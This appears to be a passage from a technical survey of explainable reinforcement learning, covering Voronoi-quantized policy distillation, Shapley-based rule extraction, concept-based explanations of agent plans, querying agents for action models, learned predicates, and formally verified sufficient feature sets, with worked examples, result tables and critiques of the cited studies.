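In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) use linear formulas instead of single actions, which suits tasks with continuous forces. They place points in the state space and assign each state to the nearest point. Each resulting region, called a Voronoi cell, has its own formula.

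The algorithm starts with one cell and fits its formula to the network's recorded actions. Then it takes states far from the cell's point and uses the critic, the part of the original agent that estimates Q-values, to evaluate the formula's actions there. It clusters the states with the lowest Q-values, adds the cluster centres as new points, and refits all the formulas.

The table compares this with choosing new points at random, averaged over 20 runs.

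| Task | Network's return | Return, critic | Return, random | Cells, critic | Cells, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

Using the critic reduced the number of cells by about half to two thirds. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking robot, neither version performed nearly as well as the network. The robot has 24 inputs and four outputs, so each cell's formulas contain 100 numbers, and 117 cells contain nearly 12,000.

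VIPER uses the gap in Q-values between actions, while Deproost and colleagues use the critic's Q-value itself, which can be low because the situation is bad rather than because the formula is bad. The delivery robot's value at the start is only 9 even if it does everything right, so this criterion could place new cells there first.

With few cells the result is readable. In one MountainCar run there were three, with the car's force F given by its position x and speed v:

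- around x = −0.880: F = −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660
- around x = −0.573: F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567
- around x = −0.175: F = 1

In the middle cell, the formula pushes a stationary car at −0.573 to the left. Once the car moves right faster than about 0.013, the formula pushes it to the right, so it helps the car build up momentum. In the last cell, the car drives right at full force. Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between cells may be too complex to give any insight, and they leave describing them to future work.

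### From Shapley values to a rule

SILVER takes an indirect route, explaining many single decisions first and then building one rule from the explanations. The method comes from Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*. It uses Shapley values, on which the SHAP method from the first section is based. In a state with n features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

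The sum runs over all sets C of other features, and v(C) is the policy's average output over the states that share the same values for the features in C, weighted by how often the policy visits them. The formula gives the average change in output when feature i becomes known, over all orders in which the features could become known.

For the delivery robot at the shelf, we can take the output to be the probability of "pick up". Over the twelve states of one delivery, this probability is 1/12 if we know nothing, 1/2 if we know only the cell, 1/6 if we know only that the gripper is empty, and 1 if we know both. Knowing the cell adds 5/12 if it comes first and 10/12 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.625. By the same calculation, the gripper's is about 0.29. The two values add up to the full increase from 1/12 to 1.

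The number of sets doubles with each added feature. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) call the amount of computation required an obstacle to using these explanations and introduce a faster approximation, FastSVERL.

SILVER turns the values into a rule in four steps:

1. It calculates the Shapley values of all features in each recorded state and stores them as a list, the state's Shapley vector.
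2. It groups the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. It looks for vectors about equally far from two cluster centres and retrieves the states they came from. There the policy should be close to switching actions.
4. It fits a linear formula f to these boundary states. With two actions, the rule is to take the first if f is positive and the second otherwise.

For one CartPole network, the formula was f = −0.193x − 0.523v − θ − ω + 0.0014, where x is the cart's position, v its velocity, θ the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity. If f is positive, the cart is pushed left. The rules for all three networks Li and colleagues tested earned the maximum of 500 points in each of ten episodes.

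In MountainCar, they report that two of the three rules did better than the networks they came from. The printed formulas don't fit this result. One is f = 0.35x − v − 0.3, where the car pushes left if f is positive. In the standard environment, the position x is at most 0.6 and the velocity v stays within ±0.07, so f is always negative and the car always pushes right. The engine is too weak to climb the hill that way. The other formula has the same problem. The rules are short enough for a reader to notice this mismatch, which means that either the features were rescaled or the formulas contain errors.

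The method was limited to two actions and a few named features. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and colleagues extended it to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, with nine actions, and Road Runner, with 18. With so many actions, a boundary state may lie near several clusters, so they label each boundary state with the action the original network takes there. They then fit trees, linear formulas or logistic regressions to the labelled states.

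They use one boundary state per pair of actions, which gives only 36 training examples for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner. Some actions never appear among the labels. One logistic regression for Road Runner has formulas for only five of the 18 actions, so it can't choose the other 13. The linear formulas treat the action's number as a quantity, so a result of 6.37 means action 6. But the numbers are arbitrary labels, and action 6 may be unrelated to actions 5 and 7. This probably helps explain why the linear formulas generally performed worst.

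The trees generally performed best, and a few slightly outscored their networks. Agreement with the network was again a poor guide to performance. A logistic regression that matched its Ms. Pac-Man network in 82.9% of states played badly, while a Road Runner tree with 54.7% agreement played better than its network. Qian and colleagues also designed a study in which 30 people trained in reinforcement learning had to work out which action the Ms. Pac-Man tree would take in given states. This tests how well people can read the tree, not the network.

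## Symbolic models built on classifiers for user concepts

A tree or formula is readable only if its features have names, and the pixels of a game image have none. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) gets the names from the user, who lists concepts such as "holding the key". A classifier for each concept learns from labelled examples to recognise it in the agent's states. The method then uses these classifiers to work out an action's preconditions and cost.

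It needs an agent that has some model of its task, for instance a simulator or a neural network, from which one can sample what an action does in a given state. The agent proposes a plan, and the user proposes an alternative. The agent runs the alternative in its own model, which shows whether it fails or merely costs more. (If it turns out to be just as good, the agent can adopt it.)

Their example comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to jump over a skull to reach a key. The agent's plan costs 20. One user suggests walking straight through the skull, which fails. Another suggests attacking the skull, an action the researchers added to the game, but attacking costs at least 500. The agent could show what happens in each case, but the user might still not know what in the scene caused it.

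### When the alternative fails

Suppose a character stands in a room with a key on a hook and a locked door. The agent plans to fetch the key and then open the door. The user asks why it doesn't go straight to the door and open it. The user has supplied four concepts: "next to the door", "holding the key", "the lamp is on" and "standing on the mat". When "open" fails, only the first is true.

The search for an explanation has four steps:

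1. It lists every concept that is false in the failing state. These are the candidates for a missing precondition, meaning something that has to be true for the action to work. Here they are the key, the lamp and the mat.
2. It samples states by taking random walks of limited length from states in the plan or the alternative.
3. In each sampled state, it tries the failed action in the agent's model. If the action works, the search removes every candidate that is false there.
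4. When the sampling budget runs out, it reports one of the remaining candidates.

| Sampled state | Holding the key | Lamp on | On the mat | "Open" works | Candidates left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | no | key, lamp, mat |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | key, lamp |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | key |

The explanation is "opening failed because you were not holding the key". The first sample has no effect because the search learns only from states where the action works.

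An action can have several preconditions, which the method joins with "and". To express "not" or "or", it adds composite concepts to the list, such as "no skull on the left". It reports only one missing precondition even if there are several, because research on how people explain things suggests that they prefer selective explanations. The result describes only the neighbourhood of the two plans, where the samples come from.

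### When the alternative costs more

Suppose the character can also force the door without the key. The agent's plan costs 8. The user's alternative costs 23, with three steps to the door at 1 each and 20 for forcing it. The method looks for concepts that explain these costs rather than just reporting them.

For any set of concepts and any action, it takes the lowest cost it has seen for that action in sampled states where all those concepts are true. This gives a statement of the form "opening costs at least this much when these things are true". The invented samples for "open" give these values:

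| Concepts true beforehand | Lowest cost of "open" |
| --- | --- |
| Next to the door | 1 |
| The bolt is closed | 1 |
| Not holding the key | 3 |
| Not holding the key, and the bolt is closed | 20 |

The search first allows one concept per action. The best lower bound on the cost of "open" is then 3, and adding the three steps gives a total of at least 6. This doesn't exceed the plan's cost of 8, so it can't serve as an explanation. With two concepts per action, the bound rises to 20 and the total to 23. The explanation is that opening costs at least 20 when the bolt is closed and the character has no key.

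The search is greedy and may use more concepts than necessary. Its cost bounds may also be too high, because the random walks may have missed lower-cost cases. The user reads "at least 20", even though this has only been shown for the sampled cases.

### Confidence and classifier errors

A candidate can survive the search by luck. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate how probable each explanation is. Let q be the probability, before any samples, that a concept is a precondition, and let p be the share of all states in which the concept is true. If it is a precondition, it must be true whenever the action works. If it isn't, they assume that it is true in a share p of those states, as it is everywhere else. When the action has worked n times and the concept was true each time, Bayes' rule gives

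P(precondition) = q / (q + (1 − q) · pⁿ)

Suppose q is 0.5 and the character holds the key in 20% of states. One successful opening raises the probability to 0.83, and three raise it to 0.99. For a concept that is true in 99.9% of states, a hundred successful openings raise the probability only to 0.52, because the concept would almost always have been true anyway.

Classifiers make mistakes, so a single "no" shouldn't rule a concept out. The method weights each "no" by the classifier's error rates. Suppose the classifier for the key misses it in 1% of the states where the character holds it and falsely detects it in 1% of the others. If the classifier outputs "no" in a state where the door opens, the probability that opening the door requires the key falls from 0.5 to about 0.012. Three "yes" outputs in other states where the door opens bring it back to 0.58. In the experiments, the search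 permanently dropped a concept once its probability fell below 0.01, so two wrong outputs in a row at the start would have removed the key.

The calculation for costs works the same way. It estimates how often the action costs at least that much in general, and how surprising it would be to see a cost that high every time the concept is true.

Both calculations assume that irrelevant concepts are unrelated to whether the action works or what it costs. Sreedharan and colleagues checked this in variants of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to target positions. A concept's frequency in states where an action worked differed from its frequency in all states by at most 0.018. For costs, the differences reached 0.11. The researchers also treated the concepts as independent of each other, although several that users had listed described nearly the same thing.

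### Tests on two games

For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers chose four failing alternatives and ten concepts for each of two screens, and added the negation of every concept. The classifiers were 99.72% accurate on average. The search found the correct precondition in all four cases with fewer than 500 samples. The researchers had made sure the list included the concept behind each failure, so the test measured whether the search could pick the right concept from 20, but not whether ordinary users would have supplied it.

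The Sokoban tests came closer to that. In one variant, pushing the box has a cost of 10 instead of 1 unless the player has first turned on a switch. In another, pushing from certain pink cells has a higher cost. Thirteen graduate students played the games and described concepts they thought relevant, 25 for the first variant and 38 for the second. The researchers removed rare concepts and added negations, which gave them 36 and 64 concepts. The search again found the expected explanations. However, scripts based on the students' descriptions labelled the training examples, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would work with hand-labelled examples.

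Confidence was above 0.99 for the cost explanations in Sokoban, but barely above 0.5 for the three alternatives on the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The main text gives 0.511 as the lowest value, while the appendix gives a mean of 0.504 for the three. These figures conflict because a mean can't be below the lowest value. Confidence was low because the missing preconditions were concepts such as "no skull on the left", which are true in nearly every state. The search still picked them because it had eliminated all other candidates, but the confidence formula evaluates each concept separately and doesn't account for that elimination.

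Three user studies followed. In each of the first two, 20 participants chose the more useful of two explanations. For failures, 19 preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action failed. For costs, participants compared the concept explanation with a list of each step's cost. In the results table, 16 preferred the concept explanation, but the appendix gives the number as 14, which would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Participants rated the completeness of their chosen explanations at 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5.

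In the third study, 48 people played the Sokoban variant in which pushing fails while the switch is off. Each time they tried an action that couldn't work, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group was told the missing precondition. The other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions an agent's network is most sensitive to, and the highlighted regions always included the switch. The group told the precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the saliency map group. This is good evidence that people learn a game's rules faster from a sentence than from a saliency map, but the study didn't test whether participants could predict what an agent would do.

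The whole method has the same gap. The explanation describes the agent's model of the task and assumes that the agent chooses well according to it. A network trained by trial and error might avoid the locked door for some unrelated reason, and the explanation would still cite the key. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that such an explanation could create undeserved trust, but suggest that it is still useful for establishing which plan is better, however the agent made its choice.

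### When the needed concept is missing

If the user had never mentioned the key, the only candidates would be the lamp and the mat, and the second and third samples would eliminate both. An empty list means that no concept in the vocabulary can explain the failure, and the method reports this instead of an explanation. In the cost search, the corresponding sign is that the bound doesn't rise above the cost of the agent's plan even with the full vocabulary.

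The signal can be a false alarm. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, some of the less accurate classifiers gave false negatives for the true precondition, so the simple version of the search returned an empty list even though the concept was available. The researchers therefore used the probabilistic version.

A missing concept can also go unnoticed, which is worse. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) warns that a system may settle on a hypothesis made of the concepts it already has instead of detecting that it needs a new one. In the example, suppose the user left out "holding the key" but supplied "the hook is empty". Whenever the door opens, the character has taken the key, so the hook is empty. The search therefore never eliminates this concept, and the user is told that opening failed because the hook was not empty. If the character took the key and dropped it on the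 floor, the hook would be empty and the door would stay locked, which would refute the explanation. But the search ignores states in which the action fails. The confidence would also be high, because the formula treats a concept that merely accompanies the real precondition as if it were the precondition. Checking for failed attempts in which all reported preconditions were true would catch this case.

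When the method detects a gap, it needs more concepts from the user, but a plain request may produce many irrelevant ones. Sreedharan and colleagues propose, but did not try, showing the user a saliency map, asking for concepts that describe the highlighted regions, and then testing each new concept with the same search.

Adding another classifier for single states can't close some gaps. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a textbook that presents the same method, assumes that user and agent already share names for the actions. Sharing names becomes difficult if the user thinks of "fetch the key" as one action but the agent's actions are single steps. *State2Explanation* (2023) extends concept explanations from preconditions and costs to any knowledge that helps people judge how useful an action is in a state. Its definition still leaves out concepts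 such as "bend arm", which describe a series of states and actions.

### Asking the agent what would happen

The search in *Bridging the Gap* learns only the part of the model needed to answer one question. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) instead reconstructs the agent's whole model of its actions, in the style of STRIPS, a planning notation from 1971 in which every action has preconditions and effects.

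Their program queries the agent only about what would happen if it started in a given state and carried out a given plan. The agent must return the number of steps it could complete and the state it ended up in. A simulator that can start from a chosen state and run the plan is enough for this, so the agent needs no information about the user's predicates or its own preconditions. If the simulator returns images, classifiers turn them into predicates.

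For each pair of an action and a predicate, the program has to fill two slots. The first records whether the action requires the predicate to be true, requires it to be false, or doesn't depend on it. The second records whether the action makes the predicate true, makes it false, or leaves it unchanged. Even two actions and five predicates allow 7¹⁰ models, about 282 million, so testing them one by one is infeasible.

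The program therefore starts with an empty model and fills one slot at a time. For "open" and "holding the key", the first slot gives three candidates:

- A: opening requires the key.
- B: opening requires that the character doesn't hold the key.
- C: the key makes no difference.

To separate A from B, a planning algorithm looks for a starting state and a plan for which the two predict different outcomes. For example, the character starts at the door with the key, and the plan is to open the door. A and C predict success, while B predicts failure. The agent answers that it completed the step and the door is open, which rules out B and every more detailed model that contains B. Each rejected candidate would have branched into three models at the next slot and nine at the one after, so early answers save the most work.

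To separate A from C, the program queries the agent about opening the door without the key, and the agent reports that it completed no steps. This fits A, but the agent might have failed because of another precondition that the program hasn't checked yet. The program therefore looks for a similar state in which the action works and varies the predicates that differ, one at a time, to find which ones affect whether the action works.

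The table shows how many questions were needed. The number of slots is twice the number of predicates times the number of actions.

| Task | Predicates | Actions | Slots | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban, from images | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors, from images | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 |

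In all ten tasks with symbolic states, the program needed fewer questions than there are slots. Verma and colleagues write that this was true of every task, but it wasn't true of Doors. The program found the correct model in both image tasks. They also compared it with FAMA, which learns from recorded runs. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept going up and down, so a user wouldn't have known when to stop.

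Verma and colleagues prove that the program always ends with models that behave exactly like the agent's, assuming that the user's predicates can express the agent's model and that every answer is correct. If "holding the key" were missing from the vocabulary, the agent could give different answers to the same question in two states with identical predicate values, and no candidate model would fit both answers. The program has no counterpart to the empty list in *Bridging the Gap*. It also doesn't allow for classifier errors, which Verma and colleagues leave to future work. The finished model describes what the agent can do and the effects of its actions, but not which possible plan it will choose.

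### Predicates that a robot learns

Labelling examples for dozens of concepts takes a lot of work. *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (Li and Silver, 2023) reduces this work by letting a robot choose which examples to ask about. The robot starts with 50 demonstrations and one positive and one negative example of each predicate. It trains several networks per predicate and averages their predictions. If the average is less than about 99% certain, the robot asks the expert a question such as "Is block 1 on block 2?" It also plans its actions to reach states where its predictions are uncertain.

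In one simulated task, the robot must cover target regions with blocks. Blocks that partly overlap a target are the hard cases, and 84% of the questions concerned the predicate "covers". Across three tasks, the robot asked far fewer questions than one that asked about everything, and solved about as many test problems. A scripted expert answered the questions, without mistakes in the main experiments. Li and Silver add that the expert's predicates may be insufficient or even unhelpful for planning.

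*Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (Li, Silver and colleagues, 2025) introduces IVNTR, a method that invents most of its predicates. People supply only those that define the goal and those that never change during a task. The method guesses how each action affects an unknown predicate. In the room with the locked door, one guess might be that "pick up" makes the predicate true, "put down" makes it false and "walk" leaves it unchanged. Each recorded action then provides training labels. The predicate should be false before every "pick up" and true afterwards, and it should have the same value before and after every "walk". The guess is good if a network can learn a classifier that fits these labels. Otherwise, the network's error helps the method choose the next guess. From the predicates learned this way, IVNTR keeps those that make planning fast and reliable.

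In six simulated tasks, IVNTR solved 77% of unseen problems on average, while most earlier approaches stayed below 35%. It also worked on a four-legged robot with an arm.

These predicates could fill the gaps in a user's vocabulary, but they don't have descriptive names. One of them, P2_1, becomes true when the robot gazes at an object or grasps it. A person could guess a phrase for a predicate from the list of actions that change it, which is a better clue to its meaning than a feature number. But IVNTR selects predicates because they help the robot plan, and they may not match any concept people have a word for.

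## The smallest set of features that fixes a state classifier's answer

A learned predicate such as P2_1 is a state classifier without a name. One clue to what it should be called is the smallest set of features that fixes its output in a given state, whatever values the other features have. Knowing how often the classifier is right doesn't help anyone name it. People may also want to know this set of features for a classifier with a clear name, such as one that predicts danger.

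### Networks that predict danger

Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, trained networks to classify the states of a physical system as positive or negative. A hybrid system combines continuous variables, such as speed, with discrete modes, such as gears. A state is positive if the system can reach an unsafe state from it within a time limit T, and negative otherwise. The user specifies T and the set of unsafe states.

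A solver or simulator can answer this question for one state at a time, but may be too slow to use while the system is running. Phan and colleagues therefore use these tools beforehand to label training states, usually 20,000. Their standard network has three hidden layers of ten neurons and classifies a new state in about a millisecond. The table compares this network with a decision tree trained on the same kind of data.

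| System | Network's accuracy | Network's false negatives | Tree's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking neuron | 99.81% | 0.10% | 99.30% |
| Pendulum on a cart | 99.98% | 0% | 99.60% |
| Quadcopter | 99.83% | 0.10% | 99.52% |
| Cruise control | 99.95% | 0.01% | 99.84% |
| Powertrain | 96.68% | 1.28% | 95.59% |
| Helicopter | 98.49% | 0.84% | 80.07% |

With a million training states, accuracy rose to 99.25% for the powertrain and 99.92% for the helicopter. The best classifiers for each system had accuracies from 99.25% to 99.98% and false-negative rates from 0% to 0.33%.

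A false negative is a dangerous state that the network classifies as harmless. The false-negative rate is a share of all test states, not of the dangerous ones. If one state in ten were dangerous, a rate of 0.33% would mean the network misses 3.3% of the dangerous states. To reduce the rate, Phan and colleagues search for false negatives with an optimisation algorithm and retrain the network on them. For the neuron, quadcopter and helicopter, this removed the false negatives within five to ten rounds and caused slightly more false alarms. For the powertrain, the rate was still 0.15% after 150 rounds.

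None of these figures shows which features decide the output. If two sensors nearly always agree in the training data, a network can use either or both with the same accuracy, but which it uses would matter if one of them failed.

### Sufficient and minimal sets

A set S of features is sufficient for a state s if every state with the same values for those features gets the same output:

f(x) = f(s) for every x with xᵢ = sᵢ for all i in S

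All features together are always sufficient, so smaller sets are more informative. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) distinguish minimal sufficient sets from minimum ones. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer features.

A simple deletion procedure finds a minimal set. It needs a verifier, a program that either proves a network's output can't change under given conditions or finds an input that changes it.

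1. Fix every feature at its value in s.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Run the verifier to check whether any values of the freed features change the output.
4. If they can, fix the feature again. If they can't, leave it free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other features. The features that remain fixed are a minimal set.

Suppose a classifier has three features that can each be 0 or 1, and outputs "safe" when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 2. State (1, 1, 1) is "safe" because the sum is 4. The procedure can free x₁ first, because x₂ and x₃ still add up to 2. Also freeing x₂ could lower the sum to 1, so x₂ has to stay fixed, and the same goes for x₃. The procedure returns {x₂, x₃}.

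If the procedure starts with x₃ instead, it can free both x₃ and x₂, because x₁ alone contributes 2. The result is {x₁}. Both sets are minimal, though only {x₁} is minimum. A user who sees only one of these sets could wrongly conclude that the features outside it don't matter.

*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes how to give all the minimal sets in one formula, called the "complete reason" for a decision. It is the most general condition that guarantees the decision and can be built from the state's own feature values with "and" and "or". For (1, 1, 1), the complete reason is "x₁ is 1, or x₂ and x₃ are both 1". For (1, 1, 0), it is only "x₁ is 1". With many features, the formula can become too long to read.

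Continuous features cause another problem, because fixing one at its exact value is very restrictive. Darwiche gives the example of a decision tree that uses age and body mass index (BMI). For a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the complete reason is that the age is at least 40 and the BMI is between 27 and 30. Darwiche's more informative "general reason" allows wider ranges, which shows how far each number could move. It is that the age is at least 18 and the BMI at least 27, or the age is at least 40 and the BMI at least 25.

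All these conditions concern the classifier's output, whether or not it is correct. If one of Phan and colleagues' networks classifies a dangerous state as harmless, a verifier can still prove which features guarantee that mistake.

### Which states count

Whether a set is sufficient depends on which states the definition's "every state" includes. Suppose x₂ and x₃ are equal in every state the system can reach. Then {x₂} is sufficient for (1, 1, 1), because x₂ = 1 implies x₃ = 1 and the sum is at least 2. A verifier without this constraint also checks states such as (0, 1, 0) and therefore rejects {x₂}.

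Both answers are correct. {x₂} is enough as long as the system works normally. If the sensor for x₃ can fail independently, one needs the answer that covers all combinations.

The choice of states also affected the accuracy that Phan and colleagues reported. The powertrain network reached 96.68% on states drawn evenly from the whole range. Networks whose training data included states the system was likely to visit reached 100% on states of that kind.

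Many verification studies restrict the states in another way, by letting each free feature move at most ε from its original value. Suppose the three features can take any value between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.4. From (1, 1, 1), the sum can fall only to 2.4, so the output stays "safe" with no feature fixed, and the empty set is sufficient. This shows the decision is stable against small changes, but it doesn't identify the features behind it.

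### Sets for a sequence of actions

Bassan and colleagues extend sufficient sets from single decisions to a sequence of actions by a trained agent. They look for features at each step that, when fixed, force the network to choose the same actions throughout. The verifier also receives rules about how one state can follow another, which often make later features redundant. In their small example, one input can't change between two steps and its value guarantees the action in both, so fixing it at the first step is enough.

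They compare four ways to find such sets:

- All steps at once: the verifier works on one large network that contains a copy of the original for every step.
- Each step separately: this ignores the rules that connect the steps, so the combined set is sufficient but may not be minimal.
- Step by step: the method finds a set for the first action, keeps it fixed and moves on to the second. The verifier then needs only one copy of the network at a time.
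- Backwards from possible changes: the method looks for groups of features that can change an action and traces each group back through the earlier steps.

The three-feature classifier illustrates the connection that the fourth method relies on. In state (1, 1, 1), no single change alters the output, but changing x₁ and x₂ together does, and so does changing x₁ and x₃ together. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each of these pairs, because otherwise both features in a pair could change and alter the output. The smallest set that meets this condition is {x₁}, which is also the minimum sufficient set.

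The tests used two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent with eight inputs moves on a 10 by 10 grid with obstacles. In TurtleBot, a wheeled robot navigates using nine inputs, mostly distance readings. The 931 GridWorld sequences and 647 TurtleBot sequences came from 200 recorded runs of up to 14 steps. The table gives average times and set sizes, and the share of sequences solved within three hours per step.

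| Goal | Method | GridWorld: time, size, solved | TurtleBot: time, size, solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | All at once | 304 s, 33, 98% | 1,084 s, 6, 91.2% |
| Minimal | Separately | 1 s, 34, 99.9% | 1 s, 24, 100% |
| Minimal | Step by step | 1 s, 18, 99.7% | 764 s, 6, 97.1% |
| Minimum | All at once | 405 s, 14, 29.8% | 2,228 s, 6, 27.1% |
| Minimum | Separately | 4 s, 35, 98.3% | 77 s, 17, 100% |
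| Minimum | Step by step | 1,396 s, 7, 17.9% | 637 s, 6, 28.8% |
| Minimum | Backwards | 39 s, 7, 99.7% | 267 s, 5, 96.8% |

The averages cover only the solved sequences, so they make methods that solved few look better than they are. Even so, the backward method is clearly the best way to find minimum sets. In one eight-step GridWorld run, fixing five of the 64 input values was enough to determine the classifier's answer. These were four of the agent's position inputs at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

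The largest "minimal" GridWorld set reported for the all-at-once method can't be minimal. It contains 112 values, which is all eight inputs at all 14 steps. But the target never moves, so its coordinates need fixing only once.

Bassan and colleagues also tested two faster methods that score each feature: SHAP, which the first section described, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. Each could select only as many features as the backward method had needed. For single decisions in GridWorld, LIME's selection was sufficient in 15% of cases and SHAP's in 2%. In TurtleBot, the figures were 20% for LIME and 23% for SHAP. For sequences of three or more steps, neither exceeded 2.1% in either task. The test was strict, because one wrong choice makes a set of the smallest possible size insufficient, and neither method aims to find sufficient sets. Still, the results show that the top-scoring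 features aren't guaranteed to be sufficient.

### Allowing exceptions

A few unusual states can keep a set from being sufficient. In the example, if only x₂ = 1 is fixed, the classifier outputs "safe" for three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₃. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) uses a probabilistic definition from earlier research, in which a set qualifies if at least a share δ of the states that match it get the same class as the state being explained. With δ at 70%, {x₂} qualifies for (1, 1, 1).

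This gives smaller sets but loses the guarantee. The share also counts every state equally, however rarely the agent visits it. The deletion procedure becomes less reliable too, because fixing an extra feature can now make a set worse. For example, the output in state (0, 1, 1) is "safe". With no features fixed, five of the eight possible states are safe, or 62.5%. With x₁ fixed at 0, only one of the four remaining states is safe, or 25%.

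Suppose δ is 60% and the procedure tries to free x₂, then x₃, then x₁. Freeing x₂ or x₃ leaves a share of 50%, so both stay fixed. Freeing x₁ meets the threshold, so the procedure ends with {x₂, x₃}. This set is not minimal, because {x₂} alone qualifies with 75%. With the exact definition, a single pass always ends with a minimal set.

### Redefining a predicate step by step

Saulières and colleagues use probabilistic sets to explain how an agent reached an outcome, such as winning a game. They start from a history, which is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a predicate that is true at the end of it. For each action, they compute the probability that the predicate will be true a fixed number of steps later if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The action's importance is this probability minus the average probability for the other available actions.

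The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this calculation is feasible only for short stretches. The method therefore works backwards:

1. It takes the last few actions and finds the most important one.
2. It looks at the state in which the agent took that action and calculates how likely the predicate is from there.
3. It searches for a small set of that state's features such that at least a share δ of the states with the same values make the predicate as likely or more so.
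4. It uses these values as the new predicate and repeats the procedure for the actions just before.

In their example, Bob works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and at the end he is not hungry. Eating is the most important of his last four actions. Just before he ate, Bob was hungry and his fridge was full, and these two features are enough on their own to keep the outcome as likely. "Hungry with a full fridge" becomes the new predicate, and shopping is the most important earlier action for reaching it.

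The researchers applied the method to histories of 12 actions in three tasks. Producing an explanation took 2 seconds for Frozen Lake (where an agent crosses slippery ice), 10 seconds for the board game Connect4, and 13 seconds for drones that spread out to observe an area.

The new predicates quickly became too specific. In Frozen Lake, the first was "13 steps from the start", which several cells satisfy. The second fixed the agent's position, its previous position and the nearest hole. Earlier actions made little difference to reaching such an exact state, and all importance scores were within 0.001 of zero. In Connect4, the second new predicate described a single board position. Three of the four moves the method selected helped build the winning diagonal, but the two earliest scored only 0.003, so they were hardly better than the alternatives.

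To save time, the method checked each set on at most ten states, so even the 100% threshold used in the drone example is a weak requirement. A set that holds in 80% of states would still pass ten random checks about 11% of the time.

### Why smallest sets are hard to find

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how the effort grows with the size of the classifier for decision trees, perceptrons and neural networks, all with yes/no features. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, as the example classifier does.

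| Task | Decision tree | Perceptron | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decide whether changing at most k features can change the output | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Count the matching states with a positive output | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

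"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. For the other classes, researchers know of no polynomial-time method and believe none exists. NP-complete problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. For coNP-complete problems, counterexamples are easy to check, and here a counterexample is a state that matches the set but gets a different output.

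Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. Showing that a small sufficient set exists requires finding a set that has no counterexample, and checking even one candidate is hard when the classifier is a neural network. #P-complete problems require counting all solutions instead of finding one.

Replacing a network with a tree makes it easy to check whether a set of features fixes the answer, so the deletion procedure finds a minimal set in polynomial time. Finding a minimum set is still hard for a tree. It is easy for a perceptron, because the features can be ranked by how much they support the output and added in that order until they fix it. In state (1, 1, 1), x₁ ranks first and is enough by itself.

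Second, allowing exceptions can make the computation harder. An exact check fails at the first counterexample, but a probabilistic check requires counting what share of all matching states get the same answer. For trees, this still takes polynomial time. For networks, Saulières and colleagues prove that even recognising a set from which no single feature can be removed is #P-hard, so they rely on samples.

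Barceló and colleagues point out that these results describe the worst case, and they don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. A small network can be easy to handle in practice. The GridWorld agents have 16 hidden neurons and the TurtleBot agents have 64. Bassan and colleagues didn't apply their methods to Phan and colleagues' classifiers, but size would probably not be an obstacle, because the standard version has 30 hidden neurons and there are at most 29 system variables. The versions with ReLU units, which are linear except for one kink, would suit exact verifiers best.

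### Larger networks

Since 2025, researchers have tried to make verified explanations work for larger networks. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, first shrink the network by merging neurons that behave similarly. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that contains the original network's output. A set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore also sufficient for the original. The reverse isn't always true, so the first set may contain features the original doesn't need. The method then enlarges the network in stages, which lets it remove more features from the set. A user can stop at any stage and still have a set that is proven sufficient.

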